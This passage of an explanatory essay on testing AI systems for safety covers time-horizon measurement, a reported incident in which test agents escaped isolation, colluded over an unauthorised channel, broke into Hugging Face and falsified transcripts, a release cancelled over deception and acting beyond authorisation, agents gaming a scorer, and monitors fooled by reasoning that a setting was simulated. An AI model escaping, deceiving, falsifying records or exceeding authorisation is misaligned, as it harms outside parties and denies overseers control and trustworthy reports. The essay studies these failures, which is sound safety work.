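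If a model attempted each of the 31 long tasks once and succeeded every time, the reasoning behind the $3/p$ rule would let us say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate was below about 9 per cent. Running each task six times adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests, because runs of the same task often have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

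METR also has to allow for errors in the human times. METR (2026) noted in March that correcting for them might cut frontier models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. Horizons vary even more with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks.

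A capability test is most useful for safety when the model fails it, because the developer can then argue that the model could not carry out a long attack even if asked. Once a model passes nearly every test, the developer has to argue that the model would not carry out such an attack or that somebody would stop it, and both claims are harder to test. METR can write longer tasks, but to time a forty-hour task it has to find skilled people willing to spend a week on it.

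### When the tests do harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see their full abilities, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 *agents*, copies of the models working on separate tasks, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently looking for information about how the test scored them.

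OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why a faulty test contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them (22 per cent), and some of these may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up. Many already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but continued because they wrongly expected a further check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

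The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. This makes the evidence from a test less reliable, because researchers use the transcript to find out what happened. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

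According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents did not affect OpenAI's customer data or services. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. In Wentworth's examples of failed iteration, people often cannot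 see the fault. Here some staff saw it, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand how serious it was.

The incident is strong evidence that the isolation around a test can itself be a safety-critical system. Switching off safeguards gives a better measurement of a model's abilities, but the more able the model is, the more harm it can do if it gets out. The F-1's engineers could set off a bomb in an engine because people kept away from the test stand, whereas OpenAI's test environment had a connection to the outside world. The incident is weak evidence about ordinary use of OpenAI's products, because the test lacked their safeguards and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

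OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and repeatedly has its strongest models try to escape. It also monitors far more of their activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Under the August rules, when an alert points to a likely serious breach, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, another agent got past its internet restrictions during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

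Other agents have broken out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. METR had documented 44 such incidents when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many times people had run such agents.

### The release that tests stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*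 adds that it did worse than the earlier model in two safety tests, which the original news report did not name.

OpenAI did not need a theory of deception to reach this decision, because it could compare two models on the same tests. Some faults in a test matter less in a comparison because they affect both results. Evaluation awareness also gives little reason to dismiss the finding. A model that hides misbehaviour when it recognises a test will look better than it is, so a bad result would, if anything, understate the problem. The exception is a model that misbehaves only because it thinks the situation isn't real.

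Mint describes a trade-off in how OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. A more persistent model may also be more willing to continue without permission, and persistence had contributed to the Hugging Face attack. The F-1's engineers had faced a similar problem when wider fuel holes cured one instability but caused another. In both cases, the developers needed tests for the original fault and for the one the fix could cause.

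This is good evidence that tests can catch a serious fault before it reaches the public, and that a company will sometimes cancel a release because of the results. It does not show what share of faults OpenAI's tests catch. Because the company did not release the model, nobody will learn how much harm it would have done.

### Automated repair

Tests are more valuable if they help researchers remove a fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether AI agents could remove faults. They chose ten known ones, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read published research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

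The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

$$c=\frac{\text{result after}-\text{result before}}{1-\text{result before}}.$$

A model that improved from 40 to 70 per cent would score 0.5. Each fault had three to five sets of test questions, and the researchers combined the scores by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that scored 0.8 on two sets and zero on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a combined score of zero. An agent therefore could not do well by improving on one set and neglecting the others.

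The agents never saw the questions, and the researchers held back another set for each fault. The leading method improved the held-back results for all ten faults. Because the researchers then used those results to choose a method for further trials, they ran a fresh check with Petri, a program that stages adversarial conversations. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one set of questions to improve on, the result did not generalise.

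The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on every one. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated method achieved 85 per cent of the possible improvement and the human idea 20 per cent. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' advantage may therefore come more from repeated trials than from better ideas.

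A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and a second review confirmed them. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods that the researchers reported. Their check for side effects was less strict and could miss a drop of about 11 points in a general ability. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten of the best methods, though never by enough to fail the check.

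In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it reached 65 per cent on a Petri test of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

This strongly supports the trial and error that Anthropic recommended in 2023, at least for faults that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and they warn that their tests only approximate behaviour in use. An agent also can't make measurable progress on a fault if nobody has written a test for it. That includes any fault that would first appear when a system could really take control, the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

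### What theory can add

Scaling laws are the nearest thing AI has to Froude's rule. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted one to a model's error in predicting text:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

$N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ is the amount of text it was trained on, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. With their published constants, the predicted error for a model with 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion pieces of text is about 1.94. If both numbers are ten times larger, the predicted error falls to about 1.81. A developer can use the equation to plan a larger model, but not to predict whether that model will be honest.

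A scaling measure could still help decide when a developer should stop and check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, describes a proposal to mark thresholds using *perplexity* ($e^L$ if $L$ uses natural logarithms) alongside other tests. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

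*Interpretability* researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. OpenAI already runs classifiers on its models' internal activity and sends suspicious patterns to other programs for investigation. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some tests after the company suppressed internal signals associated with evaluation awareness. Suppressing these signals is a good use of partial theory because it corrects a known distortion in the test. But in the Mythos 5 incident, interpretability gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Such signals, like the sensor readings from Titan's hull, are hard to interpret without records of cases that researchers already understand.

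The most ambitious proposal is *guaranteed-safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes its three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than certainty.

This approach would suit an AI system that controls the pressure in the old steel vessel. The model of the world would include the behaviour of the gas and Irwin's law of fracture, and the specification would require the stress at any crack to stay below what the metal can bear. A verifier could then check every command the system might give, including those nobody had thought to test. Engineers would still have to use measurements to establish the toughness of the steel and the size of the largest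 possible crack.

Critics doubt that this can work for general-purpose AI. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has good enough models or measurements of the physical world to turn those proofs into strong guarantees about it. The objection is strongest where people are involved. Proving that a model's advice will harm nobody would require a theory of what millions of users will do with it. Supporters can start with narrower systems, or use a proved program as a gatekeeper for an unproved one, which would be useful but would not tell a developer whether to release a general assistant.

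### A safety case for one claim

A *safety case* combines tests, theory and experience. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

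OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation.

An invented example shows what the argument might look like. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of an agent escaping and doing serious harm during a training run is below one in 1,000. It supports this with three smaller claims:

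- An agent escapes in at most one run in 100.
- The monitors miss at most one escape in 20.
- When the monitors raise an alert, staff stop the agent before it does serious harm.

If the first two risks are independent and the third claim is true, the chance of serious harm is at most one in 2,000. By the $3/p$ rule, the developer could support the figure for escapes with 300 trial runs in which strong models try and fail to escape, and the figure for monitors with 60 staged escapes, all of which the monitors catch.

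Writing the argument down makes it easier to attack. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's written reasoning that the setting was simulated. Suppose the monitors missed one escape in five because of reasoning like that. If agents escaped in one run in 100, the most that the first smaller claim allows, the risk would be at least one in 500, and the argument would no longer support the main claim. Sixty staged escapes would not reveal this problem unless some included misleading reasoning. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, so the developer could add something like them and repeat the trials.

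The claim about staff is the weakest. OpenAI's responders let a test continue after an alert in June, and the training run in September continued for hours after another alert. The developer could rely less on people by having alerts stop runs automatically, but it would then lose time to false alarms.

Another gap would remain however many trials were run on existing models, because training produces a more capable one. By the earlier calculation about novel conditions, 300 escape attempts by existing models would put no limit on the new model's chance of escape without some reason to think the models are alike. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. This was sensible, but the company has no similarity law for predicting the larger run's results from the smaller ones. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and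 doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.
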